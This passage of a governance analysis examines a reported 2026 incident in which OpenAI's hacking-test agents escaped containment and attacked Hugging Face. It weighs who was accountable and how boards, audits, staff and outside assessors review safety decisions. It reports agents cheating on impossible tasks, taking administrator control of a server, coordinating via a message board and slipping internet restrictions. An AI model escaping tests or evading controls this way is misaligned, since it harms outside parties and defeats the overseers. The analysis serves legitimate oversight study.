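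It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as making that determination themselves. If they only gave advice, someone else should have decided, and OpenAI does not identify that person. If they made the decision, a few on-call employees accepted a risk on behalf of people outside the company.

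The resumption on 7 July is harder to defend. Two days earlier, responders had discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a server, a far more serious sign than the one in June. OpenAI's staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about, as they might with any software fault. The repairs did little to reduce the models' tendency to look for new ones, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI writes only that the tests "resumed", without saying who approved this or what conditions the tests had to meet.

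OpenAI adds that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But its responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using it a month earlier. At least two groups of staff therefore had information that these leaders lacked when the company restarted the tests. A risk owner for models escaping from tests should have received both reports, so either OpenAI had no such person or the reports did not reach them.

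The delay in identifying the source of the attack on Hugging Face points to the same gap. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests a week later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains how, drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI. During their own investigation, OpenAI staff found some credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. When Hugging Face announced the incident, nobody at OpenAI seems to have had the job of checking whether the company's tests had caused it.

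Even then, OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. It then found another version from the same family running and shut that down on 29 July. Someone responsible for the risk from a model needs to know where every copy of it is.

### What the outside investigation covered

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, but mostly to study the models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and the test itself. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. Nearly all the data dated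 from 7 July or later, so the investigators could not check OpenAI's account of what staff decided in May and June.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' account, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment.

The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs the models had to attack could not be broken in the required way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time had a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, but the investigators found that these clearly told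 the agents to use only the intended method. Staff therefore set a limit in the instructions but also chose conditions that gave the agents reason to break it.

### Staff, executives and the board committee

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this description of the attack in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions may end up building the company's defence.

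The objection is fair to the shorter account, but OpenAI says more about its failings in its technical report. It admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and explains that its controls had balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

The strength of that explanation depends on what executives had been told. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *The New York Times*, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no new security measures.

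If this is accurate, executives had heard about the weak monitoring and put the release schedule first. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would then have been following a priority their leaders had already set, even if nobody had given an order about that test. The report relies partly on employees who spoke anonymously, although the reporters had seen the messages. A warning about monitoring is also not a prediction that models would attack another company. A spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to move faster.

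Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If Altman had delegated the acceptance of residual risk, Brockman or Stuckey may have approved it. If he had not, he was formally responsible for accepting risk created by decisions in which he was not closely involved.

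Altman has called the incident a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step because, he said, some dangers appear only when a system is used in the real world. Brockman added that building a system in isolation and switching it on only when it was finished would be more frightening. This is a reasonable argument for gradual release, but it does not explain the decisions in June and July, when OpenAI was running a test it meant to keep sealed and staff had already seen the containment fail.

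David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, blames the company's habits more than any one decision. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge. The repair and quick restart in July fit that description. But responsibility should also fall on the executives who set deadlines and decide whose warnings count, because they can explain their choices to a regulator.

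California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision or safety procedures and then hidden information from the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Altman rejects the state's description of events. A judgment could hold OpenAI liable without naming the person who should have stopped the test, but the case may bring out internal records that identify that person.

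Far less is public about the directors. In July, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the attack (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). The technical report also describes the roles of the committee and the Safety Advisory Group in the investigation and repairs. Neither statement shows what the committee knew beforehand. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as it discovered each incident, and what the committee did in response.

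Some evidence suggests that directors had heard about a different kind of security problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report in which five people said that concerns about information security had reached executives and the board. These included employees' excessive access to internal documents and the company's insufficient checks on some software tools. Directors could have known this without knowing that models were getting out of their test environments.

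Under Delaware law, if nobody told the committee about the events of May and June, a court would ask whether the company had a reporting system at all. OpenAI could point to a committee that has formally asked for two models to be delayed, which makes an utter failure to set up such a system hard to prove. If directors knew and consciously did nothing, they would be in much greater legal danger. The public evidence does not establish either scenario.

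It is also hard to judge the staff fairly without knowing their reasons. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have had a good argument for their choice on 27 June, or no time to work one out. Some of the people best able to explain what happened have since left. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and does not connect the dismissals to the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

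On the available evidence, the on-call staff should answer for the quality of their advice, and OpenAI's executives for most of the rest. Executives were responsible for deciding who could stop a test, what would require them to stop it and who had to be told about an escape. OpenAI nearly concedes this in its plan to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting work, and to specify which teams must respond. The plan suggests that those rights were unclear in June. The problem continued after the August plan, when another agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September and staff were again unsure whether to stop a run.

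### Dividing up the Preparedness team

OpenAI was changing who was responsible for these risks while it investigated the attack. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI disputes this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports that the company says it made only one leadership change.

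The two accounts agree that different senior people now lead the work on separate subjects, as The Next Web explains. OpenAI lists the subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and says that all the leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

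Dividing the work has advantages. Warnings sent to a central team can pile up without anyone acting on them. An expert who works alongside the engineers building a hacking test is more likely to notice that its barriers are weak, and is better placed to get them changed. Dividing the work also fits the EU code's preference for giving ownership of a risk to the people whose work creates it.

Accountability is harder to assign for dangers that cross subjects. The Hugging Face attack began in a cybersecurity test, but it also involved models cheating, cooperating without permission and evading controls. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A cybersecurity lead might reasonably treat it as an alignment problem, and an alignment researcher might leave it to the security staff. Jain is the only person in OpenAI's description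 whose job clearly covers all three subjects, so she would probably have to be responsible for any danger that falls between them.

The EU code's other requirement, a monitor who does not run research or products, is harder to reconcile with the new arrangement. The Next Web reports that in July OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation. If the subject leads and the person who checks them all answer to someone whose main job is to produce better models, the company will have moved ownership closer to the work but weakened the check on it.

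The record so far does not show that either arrangement is safer. The Preparedness team existed throughout May and June, but the warnings raised in those months led to no action. In August, after the reported split, OpenAI paused work on its model Astra, though it has not said who made that decision. The earlier warnings came from people already close to the work, so moving experts closer would not have been enough. The people who gave the warnings needed to report to a named person with the authority to stop the test.

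OpenAI has identified Jain as the executive in charge. To make ownership clear, it would also have to name the subject leads, state which of them can halt a test without asking permission, and make Jain explicitly responsible for any danger that none of them claims.

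## How these choices are reviewed and overturned

A named person with clear authority can still choose badly, so someone else has to be able to find the mistake and correct it. A check counts as review here if it meets three conditions:

- The reviewer learns of the choice.
- The reviewer is independent of the people who made it.
- The reviewer can change it.

Suppose directors read only that the filter on Larch, an imaginary model, "met its target". They still don't know what was chosen, which was a target of 99 in 100. If the head of the safety team rechecks that figure, she is judging her own team's work. An outside laboratory might know the figure and have no stake in it, but only be able to publish its disagreement.

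Even when all three conditions hold, the record of a meeting shows only that a review took place. An outsider can't tell whether the review changed anything without knowing what staff had planned beforehand. Suppose a committee asks for more data on Larch, the release slips by two weeks, and Larch goes out with the same filter. The review delayed the release but didn't reduce the danger. Requiring the filter to stop 99.5 of every 100 attempts instead of 99 would have halved the number that get through. It is also hard to judge the influence of a committee that never changes a plan, because staff who expect a strict reviewer may propose a strict limit from the start.

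### OpenAI's board committee

The clearest evidence that directors have changed a release plan comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he says "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that on many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

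Models therefore came out later than staff had intended. Not For Private Gain notes that the public has no details of when or why the committee used its power, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI strengthened a safeguard during the delays or released the same model on the same terms. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require directors to approve a release beforehand. But Kolter's account of the informal delays suggests that, in practice, staff treated the committee's final review as a step they could not skip, because a request for data holds up a release only if staff think they have to wait for the committee's answer.

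The committee probably knows much less about choices that are not brought to it as releases, and its part-time members would need staff to learn about them. Under the 2025 restructuring, the corporation must provide the nonprofit with people and resources for free, but the agreement setting this out is not public. As of September 2026, the nonprofit had hired staff for its grants and general operations but had no chief executive.

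Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in the same trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony suggests that the committee gets most of its technical knowledge from the people it oversees. It doesn't show that the nonprofit neglects oversight, because he was answering a question about safety researchers. The restructuring agreements offer one way to reduce the committee's reliance on those people, by letting the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

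Independence is also difficult when the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance", and it probably spares the company some disputes. But a director who has supported a product plan on the corporation's board may find it awkward to question the plan's safety on the nonprofit's. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the two directors added in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, each joined both boards.

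The OpenAI Foundation says that it appointed Paul Christiano in September, and that he joined the safety committee and can observe the corporation's board without voting. His appointment appears to keep the promise. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit which Anthropic credits with the idea behind frontier safety frameworks, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

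The committee has a new member who can question a safety team's figures without help and has published figures of his own. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and called the numbers subjective. These estimates do not limit what OpenAI may do, but if the committee lets a powerful model go ahead, outsiders can ask him what lowered his estimate or why he accepted the remaining risk.

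### The GPT-4 launch in India

Reviewers cannot prevent a release if they hear of it too late. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described such a case at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal safety body and not a board of directors, had evaluated the model.

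Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need safety processes it knew people followed reliably once its models became more dangerous. Microsoft's role also matters because a safety body inside one company can easily miss another company's launch. Partners therefore have to agree on who must approve a launch and how the company carrying it out will know they have approved it.

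Some accounts add that OpenAI's directors learned late of the launch in India. Campbell's account doesn't settle this because it concerns the internal safety body. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that former directors said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. Their complaints make late notice more plausible, but they don't establish when the directors were told about the launch.

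Campbell also testified for one side of a lawsuit, as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that all three witnesses the jury heard that day suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the company Musk founded. This comparison doesn't contradict her account of the launch.

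### Internal audit

Internal auditors look for problems that nobody has reported. They work for the company, or under contract to it, but report directly to the board on whether its controls work. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out four choices that an AI developer would face:

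| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions | Findings about models go out of date fastest, while findings about decision-making last longest but can miss a control that fails in practice |
| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders look more independent |
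| Frequency | Yearly, every three or six months, after an unexpected event, or continuously by software | Frequent audits stay current but take up safety staff's time |
| Access | Policies, written procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical material such as logs and model weights | Better evidence brings a greater risk of leaks |

An audit's scope determines which mistakes it can find. Before the Hugging Face attack, auditors reviewing decision-making could have asked who at OpenAI had the authority to stop a hacking test. Auditors testing systems could have set off an alert and timed the response. A company needs both kinds of audit, as the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax shows. Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, so an auditor who read only the documents might have been satisfied, but the company had left known flaws unrepaired and attackers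 used them.

Gomez and colleagues consider an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists the most flexible staffing arrangement, and it lets the most sensitive material stay with employees. A company that recruits auditors from its safety team needs a cooling-off period. Otherwise, for example, the analyst who proposed Larch's figure of 99 could end up auditing it. The arrangement can also change over time. The British bank Monzo began with an outside firm, then combined outside and internal auditors, and had a largely internal team by 2024.

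Yearly audits are normal in other industries but may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so three releases could come between yearly audits. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. These give less assurance than a full audit but could finish between two releases.

Interviews and incident records are the best evidence of a de facto policy, because written procedures show only what staff were supposed to do. Gomez and colleagues note that audits connected with the 737 MAX found that Boeing had procedures but staff had systematically failed to follow them. An auditor who interviewed the people behind Larch 2 could learn that the team had reused the old filter standard without discussing it, which no policy document would reveal. If a developer refuses access to technical material, its auditors should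 say how this limits their conclusions.

Auditors can find a bad choice, but they depend on directors or executives to change it. An internal audit team would therefore help most at a company whose board committee has the power to act but lacks people to investigate.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted internal audit in this form. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that developers mostly paid for outside tests of particular models and for security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone checked company-wide governance or compliance with the frameworks. These findings suggest that the practice was rare, but a developer may have an audit team that it does not publicise, or may have created one since then.

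### Challenges from staff

Employees often learn of a questionable choice before anyone else, but they usually have to persuade someone senior to change it. Anthropic has a reporting policy specifically for its Responsible Scaling Policy. A new version of the reporting policy, which Anthropic released to staff in February 2026 and published in March, adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

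The informal route is useful for choices that gradually become policy. An engineer who notices that Larch 2 has inherited an old standard may not think anyone has broken a rule, and would probably hesitate to accuse a colleague, but she might still ask about it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to the company's general Raising Concerns policy rather than a dedicated one. With a general policy, employees don't need to work out which document applies before reporting a problem, though a dedicated policy gives them a specific text to compare with what they have seen. Both are better suited to reporting breaches than to questioning a threshold that everyone has obeyed but that is too lax.

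The existence of a reporting channel also does not show that reports change decisions. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. The executives had the power to act, but the warning changed nothing. The same executives had set the release schedule, which a fix might have delayed. If the warning had also gone to the directors' committee, someone with less to lose from a delay could have weighed it.

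Staff also need to believe that speaking up is safe. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for that work "in real time", and employees could no longer tell where the limits were. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

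OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They added that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising them.

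An outsider cannot judge who is right without the policies and the investigation's findings. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could help someone steal a model or evade its safeguards. But even if the dismissals were justified, researchers who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid conversations that the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce that fear by sharing the rules with its staff, along with examples, without disclosing anything about the three cases.

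### Anthropic's Trust

Outside reviewers can disagree with a company without risking their jobs. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust also has a say in who the reviewers are, which makes it harder for the company to pick sympathetic ones. The regular briefings it receives should help the trustees decide when to request a review.

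This power doesn't let the trustees rewrite a report or stop a release. They have influence because they elect directors, and a chief executive would be unwise to ignore a critical review they had requested. Anthropic recorded the new power in its log of policy changes in April. As of the 26 May update, the log listed no use of it, so there is no evidence there yet that the power has changed a decision.

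An outside reviewer's findings also depend on the evidence it sees. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect much of the sensitive evidence directly. It could still identify which claims had strong support and which had little. This arrangement kept the most sensitive material inside the company, but METR had to trust that the answers were accurate and complete.

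### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company can check more for themselves. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match an Anthropic pledge to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, as thezvi recounts. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

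- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about models working against the company.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

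The longer stays are an improvement. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the team as saying these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability" than human researchers. Four months should allow people to read more of the evidence themselves.

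The assessors have less access than an employee does. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These restrictions can make unwritten rules harder to find, because a team that reuses an old threshold may mention it only in a chat message.

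OpenAI told NPR, whose report HeadTopics republished, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. A company could reasonably start with narrow access while it works out how to protect its secrets, but Altman didn't mention such a stage when he made his promise.

Mother Jones also doubts the assessors' independence, because in many cases OpenAI approves the individual team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Its objection to OpenAI choosing the staff is still sound, since a company could steer assessors away from its most critical employees without breaking any agreement.

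Apollo's terms give readers some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

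The assessors' influence comes mainly from publishing their findings, which does not give them the power to halt a training run. OpenAI's principles give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. The delay could also produce unusually good evidence of whether review works, if the published reports describe both the original problem and what OpenAI changed. In November 2026 the reports had not yet been published, so the public knew that review had been arranged but not whether it had changed anything.

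### The White House accord and Illinois

ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

An auditor and a board committee could make up for each other's weaknesses, because the auditor would have time to examine the company's choices and the committee would have the authority to change them. This would work only if the auditor reported to the committee and not only to the executives whose decisions it examines. A company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise, but the accord alone would not make that illegal.

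Illinois's audits, due from 2028, would legally require part of this. An auditor who checks only whether Larch's developer follows its own rules can confirm that the filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts. To judge whether that rate is high enough, the auditor would need a standard that the company didn't write.

### Whether review slows urgent action

People responding to an emergency may object that all this review would get in their way. Suppose someone publishes a trick that gets 20 weapons requests a day past Larch's filter. If a committee takes three days to approve a repair, 60 requests get through while staff wait. Reviewers also take up the time of the people they question. Gomez and colleagues warn that unplanned audits can strain teams that are already dealing with an incident.

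This is a strong argument against requiring approval before staff tighten a safeguard or stop a test. It is much weaker when staff want to loosen a safeguard or restart something they have stopped, because waiting then means some lost work or a later release. A company can therefore let staff stop first and explain afterwards, but require independent approval before they resume. Under such a rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could have halted the hacking test on 27 June without approval, but somebody outside the team would have had to approve the restart on 7 July.

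The recorded delays also give the objection little support. The delays Kolter described held up model releases, not safety measures. In the breach of 20 September, a failed automatic shutdown and confusion among staff caused the delay, and clearer authority would have helped staff act faster.

Some urgent decisions are harder to classify. Withdrawing a model could leave security teams without a tool they are using to repair flaws, and a hurried change to a filter could block legitimate researchers or weaken another protection. Staff who can stop work without giving reasons may also do it too often. A reviewer who examines every emergency decision within a day or two could reverse the bad ones before they do much harm. The reviewer should also track how often staff use the emergency procedure, because it will become the usual way to make changes if staff start calling ordinary ones urgent.
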